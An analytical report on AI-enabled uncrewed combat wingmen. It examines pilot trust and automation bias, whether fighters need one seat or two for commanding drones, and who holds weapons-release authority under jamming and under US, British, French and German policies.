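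Saab owns 5 percent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*, and has also been developing its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab has tested these agents on the Gripen E for about two years, in tasks that include assessing bomb damage. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that one agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios. Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, told journalists in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operations and that only the customer's ability to absorb them was delaying their use. He thought absorbing them could take months or a few years.

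That ability includes teaching pilots when to disbelieve an agent, so it may be a bigger obstacle than Nilsson implied. Saab and Helsing are still working on Centaur, and Helsing also plans to use it in the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to Dan Taylor's *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing* (2026).

### Trust outside the test programme

F-16 pilots have flown for years with Auto-GCAS, which automatically pulls the aircraft away from the ground. Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) and found that they generally accepted and trusted the system. In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that novices trusted it about as much as experienced pilots did but reported more potential for complacency.

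These findings are unusually valuable because they come from operational fighter pilots, but they are based on what pilots said rather than what they did near the ground. The system is also easier to trust than a combat agent because it does one thing, acts only at the last moment, and leaves the pilot in no doubt afterwards about whether the ground was close. A pilot who fires at a distant aircraft on an agent's cue may not find out for hours whether the cue was right. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), Valpiani told reporters that the system is a backup and that pilots still have to keep track of the terrain. A mission commander can't treat an agent in the same way if it is doing the flying.

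Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task much closer to the firing cue, but with members of the public. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience.

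Fighter pilots have far more practice at identifying aircraft, so the effect probably wouldn't be the same size for them. The pattern still matters for training, because a short introduction to AI might make pilots confident in an agent without teaching them enough to recognise its limits. However, the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test the effect of taking such a course.

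In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system made these decisions with real missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British defence ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software had classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

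Automation bias was only part of the cause. The software's definition of such a missile was too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the battery lacked communications that might have given it better information. But the crew's approval was the last check on the computer's classification, and it did not catch the error. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

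A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a crew reacting to a false ballistic-missile track. An order to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic mode led to the launch. The people involved may not have realised they were making the firing decision.

The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) counted nine ballistic-missile engagements in a war with about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A machine can therefore be very accurate on average and still be dangerous to trust when it reports something rare. The Patriot crews had no aircraft to fly, but a fighter pilot has to judge such a report while flying and may have less than a minute to do so.

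### What helps, and how long it takes

In the US Army's 2025 experiment, explanations of an agent's actions increased aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring. Those aviators weren't fighter pilots, but nothing suggests that fighter pilots would have more time to read explanations. Showing pilots what the agent is about to do may be more useful than telling them why. SoarTech designed a helmet symbol that showed the direction and force of the next turn, with a voice warning for high g-forces. This would at least let pilots brace, but it wasn't fully working when they evaluated it.

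The company also tried showing the agent's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that the estimate was hard to calculate and useful only if reliable. Agents revised their assessments several times a second, so the display had to slow the changes down enough for a person to read. Pilots responded better to a simpler indicator of whether the aircraft was attacking, neutral or defending, though some wanted to see it only when they were in trouble.

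Better evidence for stated confidence comes from other settings. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), whose work Taylor cites, tested instructor pilots dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. The pilots' trust was better calibrated when a display showed how the adviser's confidence was changing than when they knew only its overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada (2020) found that prompts shown when a person's trust seemed wrong also helped in a simulated drone task. A pilot can read a confidence number in perhaps a second, but the number has to fall in situations where the adviser is weak. If the assistant in the earlier example still shows 95 percent when it is wrong about a damaged friendly aircraft, the pilot is more likely to believe the mistake.

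Letting pilots experience automation failures in training takes no time during combat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, let some of their 24 participants experience rare failures while learning to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. This group later checked the adviser's diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training didn't remove the risk of following a wrong one. The British inquiry into the Tornado loss criticised the Patriot crews' training for neglecting false alarms, so the lesson probably applies to weapons too. However, instructors can demonstrate only the failures they know about.

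Making people decide before they see the machine's answer is the slowest remedy for overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied members of the public making decisions about food. They found that such measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people liked the most effective designs least. Dudek's software criticised German fighter pilots' own plans. This could similarly make the pilots better at catching the software's errors, but it took longer than giving them proposals. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first, but some still changed a right answer to a wrong one.

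Two fighters, each flying towards the other at 300 metres a second, get six kilometres closer in ten seconds. In a long-range engagement that starts 80 kilometres apart, a pilot probably has time to spend ten seconds identifying the target before seeing the agent's cue, and the delay is worthwhile before attacking an uncertain target. In the X-62A's passes, the aircraft would get more than five kilometres closer in that time, too fast for any remedy that requires reading or thinking. Pilots would have to learn beforehand when the agent is unreliable, and hand over control or take it back before the aircraft get that close.

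Researchers could test this on fighter pilots by adapting an existing simulator study. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, fighter pilots watched four uncrewed wingmen and had to choose one for a strike. One of the wingmen was unreliable in four of the six scenarios. Saab or DARPA could add a few wrong firing cues to such a test and vary how long the pilot has to respond. The results would show how many seconds pilots need to check a cue to avoid firing at friendly aircraft.

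## One seat or two: the J-20S and its alternatives

A pilot who is also flying may not have the seconds it takes to check a firing cue. A second crew member could check it and also give the uncrewed wingmen their orders. The Diplomat's *Are Two-Seat Fighters Obsolete* (2020) identified no fifth-generation fighter (the stealthy generation that includes the F-35) with even a proposed two-seat version. In 2024 AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, showed a model of a two-seat fifth-generation fighter, the J-20S.

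### What China has said about the J-20S

*Twin-seat J-20S stealth fighter to be unveiled* (Zhao, 2024) reports that AVIC spokesman Wu Jiwei listed the aircraft's roles as air combat, strikes on land and sea targets, jamming, and "tactical command and control", and said it could team up with uncrewed aircraft. *China debuts scale model of J-20S* (Global Times, 2024) carried much the same account from AVIC. The company does not say in either article which crew member would command the drones, how many there would be, or what controls the crew would use.

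The idea that the J-20S's second crew member would control drones came from commentators in state media. Zhang Xuefeng told Global Times that the second pilot could coordinate drones serving as distant sensors or missile carriers. Fu Qianshao, an aircraft researcher who spent decades in the Chinese air force, gave the reason that "a single pilot would be too busy" (Zhao, 2025, *Sky's no limit*). In November 2026 Wang Mingliang told state television that the rear-seat operator could manage drone formations and assign targets (Global Times, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A*). State television probably wouldn't broadcast a description the air force disliked, but Wang was commenting, not announcing policy, and none of the three men cited a trial.

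Foreign analysts are also guessing at what the second seat is for. TWZ's *China’s J-20S Two-Seat Stealth Fighter Poised For Operational Service* mentions early suggestions that the aircraft was for jamming, a job that another Chinese fighter, the J-16D, now does. TWZ thinks supporting drones is a significant part of the J-20S's mission. Janes notes that China usually reserves the letter S for trainers, and that the J-20S could train J-20 pilots as well as fight. The second seat may therefore have several purposes.

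Aita Moriki of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies goes further in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (2025), describing AI that helps the rear-seat pilot control several drones in real time and writing that such control is "becoming a reality". Aita's main evidence is the Beijing parade of September 2025, where a J-20S led a formation overhead and a new stealth drone passed by on a truck. A general had said beforehand that all the equipment on show was in active service. This is some evidence that the J-20S had reached the air force, but not that it had ever flown with the drone.

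Wei, in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone*, describes a Chinese air force promotional video from November 2025 in which a GJ-11 stealth drone flies ahead of a J-20 and a J-16D. The J-20 pilot says he is "already collaborating" with the drone. Wei doesn't say that this J-20 had two seats, and the J-16D has a second seat too, so it's unclear from the video who commanded the drone, if anyone did. In 2022, state television showed an animation of a two-seat J-20 directing a formation of stealth drones.

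Global Times' *China's J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* lists five Chinese military aircraft types for the flying displays at the Zhuhai air show of 7–13 December 2026. The J-20S isn't one of them, but a model of another two-seater, the J-10CSE, was due to appear at the show. State television described the J-10CSE as a fighter and trainer for export. The idea of using it with drones again came from an outside expert, the magazine editor Wang Yanan, who suggests in Global Times' *Two-seat export-oriented J-10CSE fighter debuts at Airshow China* that its rear-seat operator could oversee two or three drones.

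### What a second person adds and costs

In a two-seat strike fighter such as the American F-15E, the pilot flies the aircraft from the front seat, and a weapon systems officer in the back seat typically runs the targeting camera and guides the bombs. Task & Purpose contrasts this with the F-16 and the F/A-18E, whose pilots fly alone and train for both air combat and ground attack.

The officer in the back seat could take over leading the uncrewed wingmen. Suppose a missile is approaching the fighter just as a wingman's camera fails. The pilot turns away from the missile while the officer gives the wingman's task to another aircraft. A pilot flying alone has to deal with these problems one at a time. By the earlier fan-out estimate, freeing the commander from flying could raise the limit from three wingmen to six.

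The real gain is probably smaller, because two people have to keep each other informed. The officer must warn the pilot before sending a wingman across the fighter's path, and the pilot must tell the officer about a change of plan. The officer also goes through every hard turn, often without warning, which makes motion sickness and touchscreen mistakes more likely.

A second cockpit needs an ejection seat, oxygen, displays and a longer canopy. When designers add one to an existing fighter, they often take the space from a fuel tank behind the pilot, which shortens the aircraft's range. They can lengthen the fuselage instead, but that adds weight. Osborn, in *Which is Better? .. Two-Man Fighter Crew vs AI-enabled Computer Co-Pilot*, asks whether the extra weight and altered outline would also make a stealth fighter less stealthy. The outline matters because a stealth aircraft relies partly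 on its shape to deflect radar waves. Engineers may be able to shape a longer canopy well enough, but they would have to test the aircraft again.

These drawbacks are hard to quantify by comparing existing aircraft. An F-15E crew member quoted by Task & Purpose says the aircraft has noticeably more drag in a turning fight than an ordinary F-15. But the F-15E also carries additional fuel tanks along its sides, so the second seat doesn't account for all of the extra drag.

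The extra staffing is easier to estimate. A squadron of 24 single-seat fighters with one and a half crews per aircraft needs 36 pilots. With two-seat fighters it needs another 36 officers, and the loss of one aircraft may kill two people. The additional officers needn't all be qualified pilots, which matters to an air force that is short of pilots. A second seat also helps somewhat with training, because an instructor can ride along.

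The designers of a new fighter, such as Boeing's F-47 for the US Air Force or the GCAP aircraft, have to decide early whether to build it around one seat or two. France has more freedom with the Rafale F5, because the Rafale already exists in single-seat and two-seat versions. The French air force could give the drone missions to two-seat crews, but the navy flies only single-seat Rafales, so its pilots would still have to command the drones alone.

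### Flying formation while commanding drones

For their 2013 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, American officers Eric McMullen and Brian Grass measured how commanding drones affects a pilot's flying. They put 34 fighter aviators in F/A-18 simulators and told them to stay close beside a computer-generated leader. The normal distance in this formation is about 80 feet.

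After a warm-up, each aviator flew three five-minute sessions. In the first, they only had to fly in formation. In the second, they also used a targeting camera to find a tank from coordinates they received by radio. In the third, they used a tablet on the cockpit rail to command two reconnaissance drones and four attack drones. They had to search four sites, identify a missile battery in the pictures and destroy it. The software always shot down the first two attack drones, so the aviators had to try again. About three-quarters of them completed the task.

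| Session | Average distance from the leader | Average variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Formation flying only | 166 feet | 75 feet |
| With the targeting camera | 238 feet | 100 feet |
| With the drones | 281 feet | 129 feet |

The figures cover 33 aviators because McMullen and Grass excluded one who hadn't kept formation. They also smoothed the data to remove noise from the simulators' recordings, but most of the differences were significant even without smoothing.

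Both extra tasks clearly made the flying worse. Practice can't explain this, since it should have improved the flying in later sessions. The aviators had between 400 and 3,200 flight hours, and those with more hours did not hold formation significantly better while commanding the drones.

The evidence that drones are more distracting than a camera is weaker. Eight aviators used an older type of simulator, and they account for more than half of the 43-foot difference between the two tasks. Among the 25 who used the newer type, the difference was 24 feet and not statistically significant. The aviators rated the workload of the two tasks about the same.

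McMullen and Grass conclude that the results highlight the value of a second crew member, and predict that they would have been very different in a two-seat aircraft. The prediction is reasonable, but they didn't test anyone in a back seat. They chose close formation because it demands constant attention, and admit that it was unrealistic for these tasks. A pilot commanding drones would more often be on autopilot, well away from other aircraft, as the Munich pilots usually were. The distances are therefore best read as a measure of how much attention the drones took, and probably overstate the danger in normal flight.

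A direct comparison would give the same drones and the same mission to one person and then to two. The US Air Force came close to this at Eglin with the single-seat F-16C and the two-seat F-15E, but it published no workload figures for either crew.

### The case for one seat

Naval aviators had a similar argument forty years ago over the F/A-18. The U.S. Naval Institute's *One Seat Versus Two* (1986) asked whether advanced electronics had eliminated or increased the need for a radar intercept officer, the second crew member who operated a fighter's radar. Much of that officer's original work has since been automated. The F-35 points its radar and combines the results automatically, so a second crew member assigned to adjust the scan would have little to do.

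Automation could also reduce the work of commanding wingmen. Choosing an aircraft for each task, putting the tasks in order and noticing when one delays another would keep a second person busy today. The Munich planner already did much of this in a simulator, and pilots managed three wingmen with it. Better displays can help too. In an American study, pilots flew a simulated attack mission alone, first with the F-15E's displays and then with a helmet display, a large tactical map and directional sound. With the new equipment, they noticed threats faster and more often, and were slightly better at finding ground targets.

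An air force can also update a wingman's software in months, whereas a second cockpit takes up fuel and space for as long as the fighter flies. If autonomy keeps improving, an air force that buys two-seaters now will still be flying with the extra seat long after it has stopped needing the second crew member. The argument is strong and probably holds for missions in which the wingmen have simple tasks and the plan mostly works.

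The argument is less convincing when the plan fails. Unlike tuning a radar, deciding which of two damaged wingmen should protect the surveillance aircraft is not a well-defined job. Dudek kept such decisions out of his software because they were too hard to check. A second person would be most useful for making them.

An air force could get this help with one two-seater in each group of four fighters. Its crew could command the uncrewed wingmen for the whole group, which would limit the penalty in fuel and people. The other three pilots would then depend on that aircraft surviving.

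### A battle manager in another jet

In 2024 the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works tried a similar division of work. Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) describes a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 training jet who used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29 jets flown by AI. The L-29s then jointly defeated two mock enemy jets, using simulated sensors and weapons.

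Another person flew the L-39, so these flights tested roughly the arrangement that Chinese commentators describe for the J-20S. The laboratory doesn't report workload measurements or how often the L-29s won. The L-39 was also not under attack, which let the battle manager concentrate on the screen.

A larger aircraft could command the wingmen instead of a fighter or trainer. It could carry several battle managers and bigger screens, and it would rarely make hard turns. But it would be easier to detect, so it would have to stay farther from the enemy. If it were driven off, several groups of wingmen could lose their commander at once.

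### Directing wingmen from the ground

The CSIS paper *Cockpit or Command Center*, by the Washington think tank's Benjamin Jensen and three military officers, argues that the right commander depends on the mission. A pilot can react quickly to nearby events, while staff in a command centre can see more of the war and combine aircraft with ships, ground-based missiles and other forces.

| Mission | Who should command the wingmen, according to CSIS | Why |
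|---|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defences | Pilot | The situation changes quickly |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Command centre or radar aircraft | Aircraft, ships and ground batteries have to share the work |
| Attacking supply routes | Command centre | Planners select the targets and coordinate long-range weapons |
| Searching an area for mobile ground targets | Pilot | Nobody knows in advance where the targets will be |
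| Supporting troops in a ground battle | Controller on the ground with the troops | The ground battle keeps changing the plan |

In one scenario, a squadron of F-35s is hunting enemy fighters with its wingmen. The command centre learns that other enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away, and sends the wingmen to protect it. The F-35s carry on at greater risk than planned. Diverting the wingmen may be the right decision for the whole force, but a pilot who had counted on a wingman's missiles would have to change tactics immediately.

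CSIS has not tested these arrangements. Its scenarios are fictional, and Jensen and his colleagues call for war games and exercises to find out which arrangement works. Dividing control between pilots and a command centre by type of mission is sensible, but a mission can change type halfway through. If wingmen attacking a supply route meet enemy fighters, the command centre has to do the job that CSIS would give to a pilot.

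### When jamming cuts the links

Distance is the command centre's main weakness. The radio waves used for fast data links travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them. Over flat ground, a fighter at 10,000 metres can reach a wingman at 100 metres from about 450 kilometres away, while a 20-metre antenna on the ground can reach it from only about 60 kilometres. Beyond that, the centre needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay its orders, which gives the enemy another link to attack.

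A shorter link is also harder to jam. With the same radio equipment, a signal from 30 kilometres away arrives 100 times as strong as one from 300, so a jammer needs far more power to drown it out.

| Commander | When this arrangement is likely to fail | If jamming cuts the link to the wingmen |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone in a fighter | The fighter and a wingman need attention at the same moment | The pilot may still see part of the fight, but has little time to work out what the wingmen are doing |
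| Second person in a fighter | Hard manoeuvres interrupt the work, or the two crew members misunderstand each other | The officer has time to estimate where the wingmen are and to sort out their tasks when contact returns |
| Battle manager in another aircraft | Enemy fighters or missiles force the aircraft back | The battle manager may be too far away to see anything useful |
| Command centre | The local situation changes faster than reports reach the centre | The centre knows only the last plan and whatever other units report |

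While the fighter's link to its uncrewed wingmen is down, the officer in the back seat can't command them, and they follow their standing instructions whether the fighter carries one person or two.

Partial failures may cause more confusion than complete ones. Suppose jamming cuts the link between the command centre and the fighter, but both can still reach the wingmen. The centre sends two of them to protect a tanker aircraft. The pilot sees them turn away during an attack, assumes something has gone wrong and orders them back. Both orders are valid, and each commander believes the other has agreed. The wingmen's software needs a rule, set before take-off, about whose order to follow, and the pilot's display needs to show when someone else has taken command.

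## Who may release a weapon

Weapons-release authority is the right to decide to fire a weapon at a given target. When a pilot and a command centre can both give a wingman orders, an air force has to settle which of them holds that right. A mistaken order to fire is harder to reverse than a mistaken order to move, because a missile usually can't turn back after launch.

### From radar contact to missile

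Suppose Archer, the missile-carrying wingman from the opening section, meets an unidentified aircraft flying straight at it. Software could do much of the work at every step of the response.

| Step | Pilot | Cockpit assistant | Wingman's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tells Archer where to search | Combines Archer's contact with the fighter's own | Runs the radar and reports the contact |
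| Identification | Adds what no sensor reports, such as a radio call about a damaged friendly aircraft | Checks signals and flight plans, then labels the aircraft | Moves Archer to get a better look |
| Choice of target | Picks a target or accepts a recommendation | Ranks the threats | Could pick a target, if its settings allow |
| Permission | Approves, refuses or cancels | Checks the shot against the rules of engagement | Waits, counts down, or checks that an earlier permission applies |
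| Launch | Can choose the moment | Shows when Archer is in range | Flies to a firing position and releases the missile |
| Guidance | Watches for signs of a mistake | Warns if the label changes | Sends the missile new target positions |
| Abort | Orders it | Recommends it | Stops the updates, or sends an abort command if the missile accepts one |

Most of the argument over weapon release is about permission, but identifying and ranking targets has already narrowed the pilot's choice. If the assistant has labelled a friendly aircraft hostile and ranked it first, the pilot is asked to approve a shot at a single aircraft presented as an enemy.

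Aborting a shot is harder than it looks in the table. Suppose Archer fires from 44 kilometres, and the missile averages 1,000 metres a second towards an aircraft approaching at 300, so that they meet in about 34 seconds. If the missile's own radar takes over 15 kilometres from the target, Archer's updates matter only for the first 22 seconds. Even if Archer stops sending them earlier, the missile may still hit an aircraft, because it flies on towards the target's last predicted position and its radar may find a different aircraft there.

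### Three ways to give permission

With shot-by-shot approval, Archer fires at an aircraft only after the pilot has approved that shot. This is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

At level six, the pilot has a veto, so Archer announces the shot and fires unless the pilot cancels in time. Engineers often describe a person who approves every action as "in the loop" and one who supervises and can intervene as "on the loop". New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* uses the second term for the F-22 pilot who commanded a drone in 2025. That describes how the pilot managed the drone, and the pilot might not supervise a missile launch the same way.

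With area approval, the pilot permits attacks on a class of targets in one place for a limited time, such as any enemy fighter inside a 60-kilometre square until 14:15. Archer's software then determines which aircraft fit the description and when to fire. This is hard to place on the ten-level scale because a person approves the attacks, but may do so before the target aircraft have taken off.

A friendly jet flying at 250 metres a second crosses that square in four minutes. If the permission lasts 15 minutes, an aircraft the pilot knew nothing about could enter and leave the square before it expires. That aircraft's safety would depend entirely on the software identifying it correctly. A two-minute permission would reduce the danger, but the pilot would have to renew it 30 times an hour.

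An air force could choose a different arrangement for each task, as with the contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit. Archer might shoot down incoming missiles under area approval but still need the pilot's consent to attack a crewed aircraft.

### What ten seconds cost

At the closing speed from the earlier example, 600 metres a second, the two sides get six kilometres closer during a ten-second wait. Whether that matters depends on the range of their missiles. If Archer can usefully fire from 50 kilometres and the enemy from 40, Archer has ten kilometres, or just under 17 seconds, in which it can shoot and the enemy can't.

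| Arrangement | Delay | Distance at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Area approval | None | 50 km |
| Shot-by-shot approval, attentive pilot | 3 seconds | 48.2 km |
| Veto with a ten-second countdown | 10 seconds | 44 km |
| Shot-by-shot approval, busy pilot | 18 seconds | 39.2 km |

The delay when the pilot is busy is the waiting time from the earlier estimate of how many wingmen one person can command. This delay uses up Archer's whole advantage.

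Waiting out the veto countdown takes longer than getting approval from an attentive pilot. The veto saves time only when the pilot is busy, which is also when the pilot is least likely to spot a mistake. A button to skip the rest of the countdown would remove the delay for an attentive pilot but wouldn't help a busy one check for mistakes.

A better remedy is to request permission earlier. At 60 kilometres the software can already predict that Archer will be in range in about 17 seconds. If it sends the request then, even a pilot who takes 16 seconds to answer won't delay Archer. The approval may be out of date by the time of launch, so it should lapse if the target turns away, answers an identification signal or drops off the radar. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, but it doesn't help when an enemy appears without warning, such as from behind a mountain at 45 kilometres.

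### When the link fails

Under shot-by-shot approval, a wingman that loses its link before the pilot answers can't fire, though it can still turn away and release decoys. An enemy with a good jammer could therefore keep it from firing without shooting it down.

The designers have to decide in advance whether an approval still counts if the link fails between the approval and the launch. If it does, the pilot can no longer withdraw it, but if it doesn't, Archer may lose a shot that the pilot wanted. Letting each approval expire after a few seconds is a reasonable compromise.

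Area approval works best under jamming, because Archer keeps its permission and can go on firing until 14:15. This makes it attractive against a capable enemy, but it is also the main danger. If the pilot learns at 14:07 that a friendly tanker has to cross the square, jamming will keep the order to stop from reaching Archer, which can go on firing there for another eight minutes.

The veto is the least reliable arrangement when the link is down, because Archer can't tell whether the pilot agrees, is busy or never received the warning. If silence counts as consent, jamming lets Archer fire without supervision. The software should therefore fire only after the fighter's radio confirms that it received the warning, so jamming also prevents Archer from firing under this arrangement. Even with that confirmation, the pilot may not have looked at the display.

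The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. It required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft be designed not to pick new targets by themselves after losing contact. It did not rule out attacking a target that an operator had already selected.

### Who authorised the first American shot

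In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first American collaborative combat aircraft to fire a missile. According to a statement by Mark Shushnar of Anduril, its manufacturer, the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*).

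The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White adds that the aircraft can run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters could be one target and a firing range, or an area and a time limit, which would be very different arrangements. In Shushnar's account, the operator ordered an attack on a particular track, which sounds as if the operator approves each shot.

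Neither account names the operator or gives the operator's location. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) says "a human supervisor on the ground" was in charge of the fire command. It cites no source for this, and it says the aircraft sought out the target, whereas Shushnar says the software received a track. We therefore know only that a human operator gave the command. That person could plausibly have been on the ground at this stage of testing, and none of these accounts mentions a fighter pilot.

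The target existed only as data. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, insisted that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give details. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) cites a spokesperson who called the missile inert, while other reports call it live. Both descriptions would fit a missile with a working motor and no warhead.

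The test is good evidence that an order can pass from a person to an aircraft to a missile, but it did not test the operator's judgement, because there was no real aircraft to misidentify.

In November the other American wingman, the YFQ-42A, fired the same type of missile at another digital target, over the China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reports that the launch was new because the missile came from an internal weapons bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that carrying missiles inside helps keep the aircraft hard to detect on radar, but doesn't report who authorised the launch.

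An F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A in October, but the combat tasks were simulated, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Tom's Hardware lists weapons authorisation among the functions that the Air Force has to test separately. Two wingmen have fired weapons in published American flights, but no pilot was reported to be in command of either.

The published account of an Australian test is clearer about who authorised the shot. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Boeing's uncrewed wingman, destroyed a jet-powered target drone at the Woomera range. According to Boeing (2025), the MQ-28, an E-7A radar aircraft and an F/A-18F fighter took off from separate places. An operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, with responsibility for safety and for overseeing the engagement. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the MQ-28 and identified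 and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

The fighter crew identified the target, and an operator aboard the E-7A gave permission to fire. That permission was a real second check if the operator had independent information, but close to a formality if the operator saw only the fighter's track. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025) notes that Boeing and the government haven't released the control scheme or the chain of sensors used in the final moments of the engagement.

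Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", although a person authorised it. "Autonomous" evidently covers everything the aircraft did between human decisions, so it is a poor guide to who held release authority.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

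The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It permits such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track, identify and rank those targets, and time the shot. Any weapon must stay within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or seek new instructions.

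Shot-by-shot approval fits the semi-autonomous category. If the pilot can only veto a shot, the wingman would usually count as a supervised autonomous weapon, because the software has selected the target. Area approval is harder to classify. Four bombers on the pilot's radar are clearly a specific group, but approval to attack "any enemy fighter in this square before 14:15" lets the software select aircraft that nobody has seen.

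Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* questions whether the definitions distinguish finely enough between kinds of target groups. It also notes that some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A wingman that can complete the firing sequence after one command may be close to this case. The Air Force's promise that a person will decide on every release goes further than the directive, and the Air Force could change that promise without changing the aircraft.

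In NSPM-11, a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Congress was also drafting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate text whose final passage is uncertain, and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

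Britain's policy is looser about when people must be involved. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the defence ministry published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the system in real time or set limits on it beforehand. Any of the three arrangements could comply, depending on the context.

In an opinion of April 2021, the French defence ethics committee recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits people have set, and can act without any human commander assessing the situation. The committee accepted partially autonomous weapons. After assessing the situation, a commander may let these identify, classify and engage targets within set limits of time, place and conditions.

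That almost describes area approval, so the same wingman on the same mission could be partially autonomous under French policy and autonomous under American policy. People who compare national policies by their labels will miss this.

Germany's governing parties agreed in 2021 to reject lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" outside human control. The word "completely" matters because a wingman under area approval doesn't meet that description while its link works, and it is debatable whether it does once the link has failed with eight minutes left until 14:15. In the UN talks, Germany and France have supported a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest.

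Those talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States gave a group of government experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The United States and Russia both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in late 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups are calling for regulation or a ban.

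Even a protocol adopted by the conference would bind only the states that ratified it. As of December 2026, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons restricts when an American uncrewed wingman may fire. The ordinary law of war still applies, including the duties to attack only military targets and to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify who must release a weapon or when.

### Does the pilot's approval decide anything?

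People who want the pilot to keep approving weapon releases can argue that the pilot has information the sensors lack. The pilot may have heard a damaged friendly aircraft on the radio, or noticed that the "enemy" is behaving like someone lost. A pilot can also refuse a lawful shot because it would reveal the group's position, or because Archer has only two missiles left. Requiring approval also makes an identifiable person responsible for the result.

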